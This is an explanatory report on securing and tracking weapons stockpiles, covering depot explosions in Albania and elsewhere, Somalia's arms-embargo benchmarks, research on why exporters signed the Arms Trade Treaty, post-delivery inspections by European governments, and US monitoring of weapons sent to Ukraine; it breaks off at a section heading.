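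Foreign help with securing stockpiles usually begins with a count of the weapons. Technicians stamp each one and enter its serial number in a database, which also makes it easier to trace later. Donors pay for fences, locks and guard training. Storekeepers learn to keep weapons and ammunition in separate buildings, so that a thief who breaks into one can't take both, and a fire in one is less likely to set off the other. Armies can also destroy what they no longer need, so they don't have to keep paying to guard it.

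Old ammunition is often the most urgent problem. Its propellant contains a stabiliser that slowly runs out, after which the propellant can heat up and catch fire on its own.

### Explosions as a reason to accept help

The Small Arms Survey recorded 674 unplanned explosions at munitions sites in 108 countries between 1979 and 2024. Fabre and Watson (2025) report in *Linking the Unplanned Explosions at Munitions Sites Database to the Global Framework* that these explosions killed or injured more than 31,000 people. The count relies mainly on news reports and government websites, so it probably misses explosions at remote bases.

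Careless handling caused about 21 per cent of the explosions, a failure to allow for outside events 18 per cent, unsuitable storage 14.5 per cent, poor security 9.5 per cent and decaying ammunition 8 per cent. In the remaining 29 per cent the cause is unknown or the owner has not shared it. Poor security was the main cause of only about 64 of the 674 explosions. A government that fears explosions has good reason to clear old shells but much less reason to guard its rifles.

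Seized explosives can still blow up in storage. In January 2009 Cyprus confiscated explosives from a ship coming from Iran and left them in 98 containers in an open field at a naval base. They blew up in July 2011, killing at least 12 people and damaging a power station that supplied about half the island's electricity. Lazarević (2012), in *Costs and Consequences*, reports that the credit rating agency Moody's then downgraded Cyprus, partly because it expected the power cuts to hurt the economy.

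### Gërdec before and after the blast

Albania's communist rulers had stored ammunition for a war that never came. In 1992 the army held more than 194,000 tonnes of it in 955 depots. By 2008 about 100,000 tonnes of surplus remained, and the defence ministry had hired a private contractor to dismantle some of it at Gërdec, a village near the capital's airport.

The contractor worked with little oversight at a site too small for the job. Lazarević reports that the workers had too little training and allegedly included children and elderly people. They stored propellant in the open air and in containers placed too close together. On 15 March 2008 a fire in one container spread to nearby containers. The explosions lasted about 14 hours, killed 26 people, injured more than 300 and destroyed around 400 houses and businesses.

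Old ammunition was also worth money. The Tirana Times reported that workers at the plant had handled Chinese cartridges that probably went to AEY, an American company with a $300 million Pentagon contract to supply Afghanistan. American law did not allow AEY to supply Chinese ammunition under the contract. Workers said they had cleared out the cartridges before a New York Times journalist visited the area in November 2007.

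After the blast, Albania's government asked the United States to clear the site, speed up the disposal of old munitions and destroy its shoulder-fired missiles. Less than six weeks later, American diplomats were frustrated. The defence minister had still not signed the order that American contractors needed to start work, according to the U.S. Embassy in Tirana's *Gerdec Aftermath* (2008). The site commander kept trying to shrink the security zone, and police stood by while villagers returned to their houses and lit fires to clear brush. The minister had promised to hand over the missiles by 1 May, but his forces commander then told him they were still useful for air defence. The embassy blamed inexperience and confusion. The government had asked for help because it feared another explosion, but that fear did not make its officials any better at using the help.

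Albania could reasonably have paid to dispose of all its old ammunition. A UN disaster team estimated that this would cost about $68 million, or $677 a tonne, and that rebuilding and environmental work after the Gërdec explosion would cost about $41 million. On those figures, preventing one such explosion would justify the whole expense if Albania valued each of the 26 lives lost at slightly over $1 million. But the ministry would have had to find the money at once to prevent an explosion that was only a possibility.

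Practice changed afterwards. The defence minister resigned, and in March 2012 a court sentenced 19 former officials to between one and 18 years in prison, although victims' families complained that senior politicians had escaped punishment. Albania began writing a legal framework for dismantling munitions and upgrading its decrepit facilities, according to GICHD, a demining centre in Geneva. The government decided to end dismantling at Gërdec, and NATO's supply agency used $4 million from the United States to modernise a defence ministry plant that could do the work. The prison sentences may have mattered as much as the new rules, because they held officials personally responsible for a danger that had previously fallen on people living nearby.

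### Joining NATO and the European Union

Albania also had reason to clear its depots because it wanted to join NATO. Its first large project with the alliance followed from a humanitarian treaty. In 2000 Albania ratified the convention banning anti-personnel landmines, which set a deadline for destroying stocks. From January 2001 a NATO fund helped it destroy more than 1.6 million mines, according to NATO (2007). Canada and Albania sponsored the project jointly, and Albania moved the mines from about 57 stores to a plant at Mjekës. Workers there mixed the recovered TNT into blasting explosive for construction, the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention website reports, and the plant gave Albania a basis for dismantling other munitions.

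StrategyPage's *Peace Time* (2008), an article on a military news site, calls the destruction of old ammunition a condition of Albania's entry to NATO. If so, NATO did not enforce it strictly. It invited Albania to join on 3 April 2008, less than three weeks after the blast at Gërdec, when most of the ammunition was still in place. Gërdec had been dismantling 500 to 600 tons a month, so 100,000 tons would have taken about 14 to 17 years. NATO seems to have accepted a promise and some progress instead of full destruction.

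If Albania had been clearing depots only to get into NATO, it should have stopped after joining in April 2009. Lazarević put the surplus at about 75,000 tonnes in 2012, which suggests that the work went on, though the drop includes roughly 9,000 tonnes that had been at Gërdec. The United States was still providing money, so Albania could have continued because it feared explosions, because it was being paid, or both.

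Other governments in the region accepted help even when NATO entry was not an incentive. Nine countries joined a largely US-funded regional initiative to reduce stockpiles. One was Bulgaria, which had been in NATO since 2004 and had a large depot explosion near Sofia in 2008. Another was Serbia, which was not seeking membership. In October 2006, about 1,300 tonnes of munitions had blown up at a Serbian army depot in Paraćin, closing a main road for 32 hours at an estimated cost of €15 million in lost trade. Serbia wanted the shells removed and took money from both the United States and Russia, which paid for the second phase of the clean-up, worth about $6 million.

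The EU still pays for arms control in south-eastern Europe, where several countries hope to join the EU. A 2024 Council decision funds SEESAC, a regional body for small arms control. SEESAC's *Snapshot of Firearm Incidents in South East Europe* counts 3,511 firearm incidents in 2025, in which 119 people died. More than half of the incidents were weapons seizures. The EU's interest is partly in preventing crime at home, since guns from the region can reach its own cities.

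### Somalia's ten benchmarks

Somalia is a clearer test of the access motive because its reward was explicit and had a known date. The UN Security Council banned arms deliveries to the country in January 1992 and partly lifted the embargo in 2013 so that the federal government could equip its forces against Al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group linked to al-Qaeda. For many deliveries, the government still had to notify a Council committee or give it a chance to object. The government complained that this paperwork put suppliers off, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 15 September 2022 from the Secretary-General* (2022), which also proposed ten benchmarks for deciding whether to ease the embargo further.

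In November 2022 the Council welcomed the benchmarks and gave Somalia part of the reward early. Somalia could now import combat drones, larger mortars and portable surface-to-air missiles unless the committee objected within five working days, according to Polity's *UN extends Somalia arms embargo amid government dissatisfaction* (2022). An American diplomat told the Council he hoped progress would continue and allow further easing, United Nations records show.

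UN teams assessed the benchmarks shortly before the embargo ended, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 15 September 2023 from the Secretary-General* (2023), and about a year later, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 15 October 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024):

| Benchmark | September 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and import rules | A decree and 11 procedures in force, a firearms bill before parliament | A procurement policy approved, the firearms bill still under review, no full import control system |
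| Action plan | A one-year plan | A new one-year plan without deadlines |
| Coordinating body | No formal mechanism | A department with four staff |
| Marking and accounting | About 15,600 weapons registered digitally, ammunition not properly accounted for | About 31,300 army and police weapons registered, ammunition stocks still missing from the database |
| Secure stores | 70 of 140 audited armouries working, no safe store for high explosives | The same, with one new armoury and one repaired in Mogadishu |
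| Checking deliveries | 3,057 weapons matched to delivery notices | 3,578 matched |
| Tracing captured weapons | About 56 in the database | 109 |
| Training | 493 people trained, no overall plan | Training continued, no overall plan or updated figures |
| Sexual violence by forces | No register of offenders, three cases under way | A bill awaiting parliament, no news of the three cases |
| Child soldiers and detained children | Screening guidelines endorsed | Guidelines in use, but many more children detained |

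Eight of the benchmarks deal with keeping track of weapons. The other two cover how Somali forces treat women and children, which is much closer to the purpose of humanitarian law. Neither kept the Council from lifting the embargo.

In August 2023 the Somali government acknowledged that the embargo had encouraged responsible weapons management, which comes close to admitting that it adopted controls to gain access to arms. In November it proposed a separate resolution that would lift the embargo and list Somalia's commitments, according to Security Council Report's *Votes to Renew the Sanctions Regime on Al-Shabaab* (2023). On 1 December the Council voted unanimously to lift the embargo on the government, and told Somalia to carry out its weapons strategy and stop imported arms from being resold. The United Nations' *Security Council Lifts Arms Embargo on Federal Government of Somalia* (2023)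 records China's objection that the government still had to give the Council a list of imported weapons. African Union troops were due to leave by the end of 2024, so the Council had reason to let the Somali army import arms whether or not the government had met every benchmark.

Somalia's army had registered 8,400 weapons by August 2023, 20,710 by later that year, and 22,387 by August 2024, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 15 October 2024 from the Chair* (2024), which carries a report by the Council's panel of experts. Nearly nine tenths of the increase came in 2023, around the time of the vote. The police registered only 54 more weapons in 2024. This pattern fits the access motive, but there are other possible explanations. Officials may have copied older records into the new database in 2023, and the remaining unregistered weapons were probably in outlying states, where registration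 depended on teams travelling from Mogadishu.

### What the monitors still found missing

Somalia's government received about 44,000 weapons between 2013 and September 2023. By May 2024, a joint team of Somali officials and experts from Conflict Armament Research had matched only 8 per cent of them to delivery notices. The team did not always receive the notices, and those it did receive rarely contained serial numbers. Supplier governments had written many of the notices, so Somalia was not solely responsible for the low match rate.

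The panel of experts found worse problems outside the armouries. On 15 July 2024, civilians and clan militia seized two trucks of weapons at Abudwak, near the Ethiopian border, in the largest recorded diversion since the embargo ended. Some of the weapons were made as recently as 2023. So many weapons reached the black market that prices reportedly fell. Somalia's cabinet then approved the procurement policy and a ban on private arms trading, apparently in reaction to the embarrassing loss.

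Al-Shabaab also took weapons directly from the army. In 2025 its fighters briefly seized several towns after Somali units withdrew, and captured significant quantities of weapons from army stockpiles, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 28 November 2025 from the Chair* (2025). In March they ambushed army units and took several vehicles, one carrying an anti-aircraft cannon. Weapon marks and databases may show which unit lost a weapon, but they cannot prevent an assault on a base. Fences and locks do little to stop one either, and a well-stocked depot in a weakly defended town may attract an attack.

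Monitoring grew weaker after the embargo ended. In 2024 the panel suspended its visits while it negotiated terms of cooperation with the government. Somalia submitted its first required report in May 2024, but not the list of private security companies allowed to import arms. The panel made no visits in 2025, mainly because the UN appointed its first members only in September. The Council has since extended the panel's mandate to 30 December 2026, according to Dawan Africa's *All weapons shipments into Somalia must be reported*.

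### What donors wanted

Between 1993 and early 2011 the United States spent more than $1.9 billion in 81 countries, according to a State Department fact sheet. That figure includes clearing landmines, so it overstates spending on depots. In fiscal 2010 the department's weapons removal office spent $161.5 million in 43 countries. Between 2001 and early 2011 American programmes destroyed 1.5 million weapons and 90,000 tons of ammunition, slightly less ammunition than Albania alone had wanted to get rid of in 2008.

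American officials give both humanitarian and selfish reasons for the spending. In *U.S. Department of State*, the head of the weapons removal office said its advice to foreign depots protects civilians, American citizens abroad and American troops. The office's emergency team can leave within 48 hours and has worked in 35 countries, including Kiribati, Palau and Tuvalu, where it is hard to see a terrorist threat to Americans. In Albania, though, officials who came to help after a disaster involving old shells also pressed for the shoulder-fired missiles, the weapons most dangerous to American aircraft.

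Foreigners were also at risk from some of the depots they helped to clear. Somalia's main armoury is in the area of Mogadishu's international airport, where many foreign diplomats and UN staff live and work. In May 2024 Turkish teams destroyed about 16,000 Turkish-supplied mortar rounds there that were no longer fit for use. By late August the Somali government had moved the remaining high explosives out, but it still had no safe place for them, so other people in Mogadishu remained in danger.

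### What remained after the money

The State Department's fact sheet gives spending, destruction totals and a fall in landmine casualties, but not how many depots were still well guarded a few years after the help. In Somalia, builders finished a new ammunition store at Jazeera, outside Mogadishu, but the government decided in 2023 not to use it, citing security, logistics and cost, and it was still empty in 2024. That year a shortage of funds also halted the UN's training for police who dispose of explosives.

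Albania kept more of what it received. The plant at Mjekës remained after the landmine project ended, and the defence ministry had people who knew how to dismantle shells. In April 2012, budget pressure made the United States hand back the most dangerous part of the Gërdec clean-up, and Albania's army had to take it over. Even a government that fears explosions needs equipment and trained staff to continue the work after a donor leaves, and Albania had some of both.

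Fear of depot accidents probably lasted longest as a motive, at least in countries able to act on it. Old shells stay dangerous after a country joins NATO, but a benefit such as membership gives less reason for further effort once the country has it. Foreign governments gave Albania and Somalia much of what they wanted, a NATO invitation and the end of an arms embargo respectively, well before either country had finished the work on its depots. Donors could keep more influence by releasing such benefits in stages, but both decisions had political purposes unrelated to depots.

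Fear of accidents, however, does little to stop small thefts. Somalia's defence minister admitted in 2024 that officers from an American-trained commando unit had helped divert supplies. Even a well-secured depot depends on the honesty of the people who run it. Al-Shabaab seems to have recognised this risk without foreign help. UN experts found serial numbers and armoury stickers on weapons captured from the group, signs that it kept systematic records of its own guns.

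## 2003 to 2021: reputation, scandal and inspections in the buyer's country

A government that refuses to sell rifles to an abusive army gives up a sale to protect people abroad, whereas clearing an old depot protects its own people. Exporting democracies had long resisted shared rules on such sales. But in 1998 the members of the European Union adopted a code of conduct for arms exports, and in April 2013 nearly all the big exporters backed the Arms Trade Treaty at the UN.

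In *Dangerous Trade* (2015), the political scientist Jennifer Erickson argues that these governments signed mainly to protect their standing abroad. In her account, they changed their sales much less than their promises, and mostly where a scandal could embarrass them at home.

### Why the exporters signed

Erickson drew on 67 interviews with officials, campaigners, arms companies and experts, most of them in Britain, France, Germany, Belgium and the United States. *Roundtable 9-14* (Wohlforth, Busby and colleagues, 2017), a set of reviews with her reply, describes what she heard. Officials brought up reputation without prompting. They remembered the praise that governments had won for banning landmines in 1997 and hoped for the same. Before 2009 they also wanted to avoid being associated with the United States, the treaty's best-known opponent. They expected the new rules to limit their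 sales and freedom of action, and doubted that the rules would do much to reduce wars or abuses.

Pressure at home doesn't explain the change in most of these countries. Few voters paid attention to arms exports, and defence companies disliked the new rules. The companies began to support the rules only once they saw that governments would go ahead anyway, mainly to influence the wording.

Britain was the exception. It had let arms reach Iraq in the 1980s despite its own restrictions, and in the 1991 Gulf War Iraqi forces used British arms against British soldiers. The Labour Party made the scandal an issue in the 1997 election, which it won after promising to clean up the arms trade. In government, Labour led the work on the EU code and later on the treaty. Officials in other European countries told Erickson that they found it hard to oppose rules that Britain supported.

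Britain also had a commercial reason to spread its rules, because shared limits lower L in the decision rule for every exporter that accepts them. Joshua Busby, one of the reviewers, thinks this may explain more than Erickson allows, but that the reason is weaker if buyers can go to sellers such as China, which did not support the treaty.

The United States objected to the Arms Trade Treaty until 2009, when the Obama administration reversed that policy. To keep the country in the talks, the treaty's sponsors left out any ban on supplying armed groups. The United States therefore kept the freedom to arm rebels that it had defended in the UN talks on small arms. It signed the treaty but had not ratified it by 2017. India had wanted the ban and abstained in the final votes, as did China and Russia.

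Erickson's evidence is thinnest for the United States, the largest arms exporter. She held only five interviews there, compared with 18 in Belgium.

### Whether sales changed

Erickson also compared the arms exports of 22 leading suppliers between 1981 and 2010 with the human rights records of their customers. For most of that time, a government's treatment of its own people made little difference to the arms it could buy. Sales of small arms to the worst abusers seemed to fall slightly in the mid-2000s. This apparent decline disappeared when she used a moving-window regression, which repeats the estimate over successive short periods to show whether a relationship changes over time.

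The treaty did not obviously change this. Critics quoted by Boston College, Erickson's university, pointed out that France, Italy and Britain kept arming Egypt during its crackdown on dissent, and that Britain signed an arms deal with Saudi Arabia while Saudi forces were attacking Yemen. Erickson told the college that "governments will keep on doing what they want to do" unless somebody pays attention.

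In her account, a sale can become a scandal only if the government publishes enough about its exports for outsiders to notice and campaigners are looking. Campaign groups were scarce in the United States and French-speaking Belgium and had only begun to grow in France, and officials in all three places worried less about scandal than German officials did. Governments rarely lose elections over arms scandals, but officials told her that they took more care over deals likely to attract the press.

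That part of her argument is weaker than the part about signing. It relies on what officials said about their own caution, and the export figures show little sign of that caution, although a few refused deals would be hard to see in national totals.

Governments seem to keep more specific promises better. Erickson (2013), in *Stopping the legal flow of weapons*, tested whether states obey the arms embargoes they declare, and found that on average they do, even when nobody can punish them for cheating. She paired each of 22 suppliers with 189 possible buyers in every year from 1981 to 2004. Suppliers transferred small arms in about a third of the cases without an embargo and a fifth of those with a partial one. After accounting for the buyer's wealth, oil, alliances and type of government, she found that an embargo lowered the chance of a small arms sale by about six percentage points. Full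 embargoes had restrained sales of large weapons since the 1980s, but small arms sales only from 1995, about when governments began to treat small arms as a problem.

Erickson's figures cover only recorded, legal sales, so a supplier that smuggled arms would appear to comply. They also count small-arms sales of all sizes the same, because the records seldom give reliable quantities. Governments may also tend to embargo countries that they would not have armed anyway, which is the problem that Downs and colleagues saw in treaties with good compliance records. Erickson repeated the test using only buyers with wars, poor human rights records, nuclear programmes or links to terrorism, and the result held. This weakens the objection, though a supplier could still have had its own reasons to stop selling.

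The wording of a promise probably explains much of the difference between her two findings. An embargo names a country, so any sale to it is a breach, while a test like the treaty's "overriding risk" leaves room for judgement. Vague embargoes leave room for judgement too. The EU's embargo on China does not define which arms it covers, and France, Germany, Italy and Britain went on selling China some defence goods.

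Baronchelli, Caruso and Ricciuti (2021), in *Trade in Small Arms and Light Weapons*, reached a similar result with later data. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their wealth and the distance between them, to estimate how far an embargo pushes trade below the predicted level. Between 1990 and 2017, embargoes cut recorded small arms exports to the target by 33 per cent. EU embargoes cut them by 37 per cent, while UN embargoes had no clear effect, perhaps because a small group of similar countries can agree and act together more easily. This supports Erickson only in part, since the estimate covers every exporter, including those that never joined the embargo. Those that did join may have cut their own sales by more than a third.

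Baronchelli and colleagues found no sign that the neighbours of embargoed countries bought more small arms, as they might if they were passing weapons across the border. In *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes*, Bove and Böhmelt (2021) had no direct evidence of smuggling, but found that arms imports rose in countries next to embargoed states at war. Both results may be right, because demand for smuggled weapons is presumably highest in countries at war. If so, some suppliers formally comply with an embargo while their sales to neighbouring countries help the embargoed state get around it.

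### Swiss grenades and German rifles

A supplier that sells only to approved buyers can still lose track of its weapons within a few years, and in 2008 few suppliers checked. *Who's Buying?*, a Small Arms Survey study published that year, concluded that ten leading exporters of small arms made too little use of delivery certificates like CoCom's and largely neglected later monitoring. Only the United States and Britain monitored weapons after delivery, and Britain did so rarely. Some of the British checks were on how buyers used the weapons rather than whether they still had them. Diplomats watched whether India was breaking the terms of sale by using British equipment in Kashmir, and whether Israel was doing so in the Palestinian territories.

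Without checks after delivery, suppliers depended on end-user certificates, which were easy to abuse. A trafficker could buy a blank Rwandan certificate for $200. A Polish official approved a sale to the People's Democratic Republic of Yemen two years after that country had ceased to exist, and the weapons went to Croatia. Exporters still had reasons to concentrate on checks before licensing. They can check a buyer more easily while the weapons are still at home, they need the buyer's consent to inspect after delivery, and their embassies often lack the time or expertise for inspections.

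In 2005 howitzers that Switzerland had sold to the United Arab Emirates turned up in Morocco. The Swiss government suspended arms exports to the Emirates until July 2006, and that year it began adding a clause to its end-user certificates that allowed Swiss inspections. But Swiss officials were sceptical and carried out no inspections for the next six years, according to *Post-shipment Control Measures*, a study by Varisco, Brockmann and Robin (2020) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In 2011 Swiss ammunition sold to Qatar appeared in Libya. In 2012 Swiss hand grenades sold to the Emirates appeared in Syria, and Swiss investigators found that the Emirates had passed them to Jordan in breach of their certificate. Switzerland tightened its rules that year and sent its first inspectors to the Emirates.

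The timing fits Erickson's account well, because Switzerland had held this power since 2006 but started to use it only after further embarrassments. The later inspections fit less well with the idea that concern for reputation produces a burst of effort that fades with the news. By late 2020 Switzerland had made 46 inspections in 32 countries, and its officials still aimed for five to ten a year. The work took only one full-time post, so there was little reason to stop.

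In Germany the scandal was over Heckler & Koch's G36 rifles. Some reached Mexican states to which Germany had barred deliveries, and others turned up in Libya during the 2011 uprising. Officials first discussed inspections in 2013 and 2014, and these cases sped up the decision. In March 2015 the government began requiring foreign buyers of small arms to promise not to pass them on, even to another user in their own country, which closed the gap that the Mexican case had exposed. It announced inspections that July. Heckler & Koch employees were also at fault, and in 2019 a Stuttgart court gave two of them suspended sentences for illegal exports.

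Embarrassment was one reason for the German inspections, and the Arms Trade Treaty, which Germany had ratified, was another. A German export control official told Varisco and colleagues that the treaty's focus on diversion added to the case for the inspections. The treaty may have changed conduct a little, at least in a country that was already embarrassed.

### How an inspection works

Before Germany licenses a weapons export, the buyer's government must sign an end-user certificate that allows German officials to inspect the weapons on site. The inspectors come two or three years after delivery. In a trial phase that began in 2017, a committee of ministers chose which deliveries to check. The export control office, known as BAFA, then had to find the right people in the buyer's government, explain the purpose and agree on a time and place. The process took six to twelve months. It went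 faster in countries where Swiss inspectors had already been, because the hosts knew what to expect.

Two BAFA officials and a German diplomat make the visit. They compare the weapons' serial numbers with the list the exporter gave BAFA before shipment, according to IANSA and IPIS's *Post-Shipment Control of Small Arms and Light Weapons* (2022), a briefing by a campaign network and a research institute. Sometimes they also take a weapon apart and put it back together. If the delivery was large, they may check only a sample.

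A sample can be enough if the inspectors choose it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rifles are missing. If the inspectors pick 60 serial numbers at random and ask to see those rifles, the chance that all 60 are there is less than 5 per cent. If the host picks the 60, the inspectors learn almost nothing. Advance notice is less of a problem than it seems, because a host that has sold some of its rifles would have to get those same rifles back rather than substitute similar ones.

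Swiss officials sort countries into four groups based on the risk of diversion, past cases, war, stability, human rights, and the danger that the buyer will use the weapons against civilians. Humanitarian concerns therefore affect which countries they visit, although during a visit they check only whether the buyer still has the weapons. They inspect only weapons held by state bodies such as armies and police forces. They exclude ammunition because armies use it up, so the inspections would not cover cartridges like those found in Libya.

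Czechia uses inspections to approve sales that it might otherwise refuse. If its foreign ministry sees a risk of diversion, it can ask the buyer for written permission to visit, and embassy staff later check whether the equipment is there. The visits make some risky sales safer, but an inspection clause can also increase the number of weapons going to doubtful buyers.

Breaches are harder to punish than to find. The end-user certificate is often only a declaration of honour, so the exporter may have no legal remedy unless the sales contract includes the same promise. Usually it can only refuse the next licence. Czechia stops selling military equipment to a buyer that refuses a visit or cannot explain missing items, and it warns other EU governments. American officials can also refer a case to law enforcement. *Post-export controls* (Camello, 2021), written for GRIP, reported that Germany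 had not yet decided on its penalties in 2021 because its inspectors had found no breach.

Refusing a buyer's next licence works only if the buyer wants more from the same seller. A 2020 French parliamentary report gave this as one reason for not copying the United States, since France's customers do not depend on it as America's do. It also said France lacked the staff and hardly made small arms any more.

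### What the inspectors found

| Programme | Visits | What inspectors check | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| US State Department, 2019 | 102 | Selected commercial arms exports | 5 unauthorised transfers |
| Switzerland, 2012 to 2020 | 46 | Finished weapons held by state bodies | No count reported |
| Germany, 2017 to 2020 | 9 | Small arms and light weapons held by state bodies | None |
| Czechia | Up to 10 a year | Mostly aircraft and armoured vehicles | Results not public |

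These counts come from Varisco and colleagues, and the information that the Czech results are secret comes from Camello. Camello lists only eight German visits, leaving out one to Trinidad and Tobago.

Nine visits that found no breach are weak evidence that German weapons stay where they should. If one delivery in ten had gone astray, nine visits to randomly chosen deliveries would still find nothing about 39 per cent of the time, and if one in four had, about 8 per cent of the time. The five breaches found in 102 American visits suggest that the problem is real, but officials pick suspicious cases, so the share among all exports is probably lower. The visits are also rare. The American ones equalled less than half a per cent of the licence applications that officials assessed that year, and the Czech ones just under 1 per cent.

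Inspections may also prevent breaches that nobody can count. A buyer that expects a visit has a reason to keep its rifles, so an inspection that finds nothing wrong may be a success. The published figures don't show whether such a buyer was deterred or never meant to sell the rifles.

### Governments that held back

Flanders, Bulgaria and Portugal have had laws for years that allow inspections abroad, but Camello found no sign that any of them had made one. Their industries mostly produce components and sell them largely within the EU, so they have little to inspect and the laws place almost no burden on them. Flemish officials also say that refusing a licence is often better than approving a sale risky enough to need an inspection. Britain's parliamentary committees had discussed inspections on and off since 2004, but in 2018 the government still doubted that the results would justify the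 effort.

South Africa tried to insist on inspections in the buyer's country but gave way. A clause in its end-user certificates let its officials visit the buyer's facilities, and in late 2019 it blocked arms exports to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Oman and Algeria after they refused such visits. The Saudis and the Emiratis reportedly called the visits a violation of their sovereignty. A South African trade union warned that the clause threatened jobs, and defence firms lobbied against it. In May 2020 the government reworded the clause so that any check would take place "through diplomatic process".

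In the decision rule, L had become too large. But the Emirates had already admitted Swiss and German inspectors, so they did not object to every inspection. They may have found South Africa easier to refuse, either because they needed its weapons less or because they knew how much it needed the orders. EU governments could make themselves harder to refuse by inspecting to a common standard, as Varisco and colleagues propose.

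### Whether anyone meant it

Some scholars give more credit to humanitarian conviction than Erickson does. Denise Garcia, who reviewed the book very favourably, places the treaty in a tradition that goes back to the first Geneva Convention of 1864. In this view, governments signed because they had come to accept that arming abusers is wrong. Efrat's survey offers some support, since governments that spent a larger share of their aid on humanitarian purposes wanted stricter rules on small arms.

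The campaigners were almost certainly sincere, since they had no exports to protect. Erickson's own explanation depends on them, because a government can be ashamed of a sale only if other people object to it on principle.

The evidence about officials is harder to interpret. Many of those Erickson interviewed doubted that the rules would help, and exports barely changed. Both are evidence against the view that officials acted out of conviction. But Busby points out that most of the treaty's negotiators came from foreign ministries, which care more about a country's image than trade ministries do. Exports could have barely changed even if these diplomats believed in the treaty, because they could still have lost most of the arguments over particular sales.

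Busby also suggests a selfish motive other than reputation. Uncontrolled sales in the 1990s and 2000s were feeding wars that harmed the exporters themselves, so stricter rules may have served their own security. Erickson answers that her interviewees did not expect the rules to have that effect. This is persuasive for the treaty but less so for Britain, whose soldiers had faced British arms. Concern for reputation best explains why so many governments signed at about the same time and then kept selling arms much as before, but humanitarian conviction better explains why the rules are about abuses at all and why breaking them is embarrassing.

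Spain's experience suggests that a government can have both motives and still put a contract first. In September 2018 it tried to cancel a sale of 400 guided bombs to Saudi Arabia, which was fighting in Yemen, and then decided to send them. The trade ministry announced the same month that it wanted to inspect Spanish weapons abroad. The necessary decree followed in April 2020, but Spain had not carried out an inspection by the end of that year. The objection to the sale was about where Saudi pilots would drop the bombs, which an inspector cannot learn by counting bombs in a depot. Spain's new certificate can also forbid the buyer to use weapons outside its own borders, which comes closer to addressing that objection.

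## 2022 to 2026: keeping count of weapons sent to Ukraine

Swiss and German inspectors visit on dates agreed with the host country, but from February 2022 the United States had to keep track of weapons during a war, and its own staff could not go near the front. By September 2023 it had authorised about $42 billion in arms and other military aid for Ukraine, according to GAO's *Ukraine* (2024).

### How enhanced monitoring works

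Since 1996 American law has required the government to monitor, as far as practicable, what other countries do with the arms it gives or sells them. Under the Pentagon's programme for this, Golden Sentry, most equipment gets only routine monitoring, which means embassy staff must look at some of it every three months and usually do so while on other business. GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022) reports that one such check in Central America consisted of seeing a social media post about a plane carrying Covid-19 vaccines.

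Enhanced monitoring is much stricter. The Pentagon reserves it for items that contain sensitive technology, are easy to divert, or would do serious damage in the wrong hands. In Ukraine these included Stinger missiles and their gripstocks (the reusable firing handles), Javelin anti-tank missiles and their launch units, Switchblade attack drones and portable night-vision devices. In peacetime the checks work like this:

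1. The branch of the armed forces that supplies the item sends its serial number to a central database.
2. American officials in the receiving country find the item and read its number within 90 days of arrival.
3. They count every item again each year and inspect the locks, fences and guards where the army stores it.
4. The receiving army reports any item it has fired, lost or destroyed.

An item is overdue if nobody has counted it within 90 days of its entry in the database, or within a year of the last count. An overdue item is not necessarily missing. If soldiers fire a Stinger in its third week in Ukraine, it will become overdue and stay so until someone reports its serial number.

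The war interrupted all of this. The United States ordered most of its embassy staff out of Kyiv on 12 February 2022 and suspended the checks six days later. In July officials began counting items at supply hubs in Poland, and that autumn they gave Ukrainian troops ten barcode scanners, which stayed at depots behind the front. Ukraine's armed forces also agreed to count the items themselves every three months, or every six for night-vision devices, and to report losses within four days. In December the Pentagon changed its rules to accept such counts. Ukraine was now largely vouching for itself, as a buyer does with an end-user certificate, although American officials could compare its lists with shipping records and earlier lists.

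### What the auditors counted

The Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, had criticised Ukraine's records before the invasion. In August 2020 it advised the Pentagon not to support Ukraine's eligibility for more night-vision devices until Ukraine reported losses on time, and the Pentagon later followed this advice. In October 2022 the inspector general reported that the few Americans in Ukraine could not monitor weapons as the rules required. It made no recommendations because the Pentagon was already looking for other methods.

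The audit that drew the most attention, the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (January 2024), found that equipment worth about $1 billion was overdue. The first three rows of the table come from that audit, and the last comes from a follow-up in December 2024.

| Date | Share of items overdue | Value overdue |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2023 | 87% | Not given |
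| 2 June 2023 | 60% | $1.005 billion of $1.699 billion (59%) |
| 12 July 2023 | 56% | Not given |
| 31 May 2024 | 12% | $200 million of $2.61 billion (about 8%) |

Most of the overdue items in the January report were night-vision devices, according to Federal Times (2024). Much of the fault lay with the United States. In February 2023 the database still lacked more than half of the Stinger gripstocks sent to Ukraine, and staff entered some of them 7 to 15 months after delivery. The Air Force office in charge of one air-to-air missile did not know it had to submit serial numbers. GAO had found similar problems in American Stinger records in 2004, when the buyers were at peace, so the war does not fully explain the gaps.

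The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Accountability of Lost or Destroyed Defense Articles* (June 2024) found that Ukraine had reported losing equipment worth $62.2 million up to November 2023, but that some reports were late or incomplete. US European Command did not consistently analyse the reports, so it could have overlooked signs that Russia had captured a weapon.

The December follow-up, the DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024), explains the fall to 12 per cent. American staff had become faster, recording 97 per cent of a sample of directly supplied items within 45 days of transfer. Ukraine had also begun listing the serial numbers of fired missiles in its quarterly reports, and officials took items off the overdue list when Ukraine reported them fired, lost or destroyed.

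The correction was justified, but it makes the lower figure depend on Ukrainian reports that Americans often could not check. A missile that an army has reported as fired is the easiest to sell, because nobody will ask to see it. Ukraine listed 421 items as still in its possession after reporting them lost, destroyed or fired. These look more like record-keeping errors than thefts, since a thief would be unlikely to list the items again.

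The largest remaining gap was in American weapons that other countries had passed to Ukraine with Washington's consent. In a sample of 175 such items, 30 per cent had no inventory record, and only one of the 50 Stingers had received a first check. In one batch of Stingers and gripstocks, 99 per cent had no inventory record, but an American official in the donor country believed that the weapons had never left that country. The inspector general's *Evaluation of the Demilitarization of Damaged and Destroyed Defense Articles* (2025), published that August, examined how well the Pentagon made wrecked equipment unusable.

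### What they found about diversion

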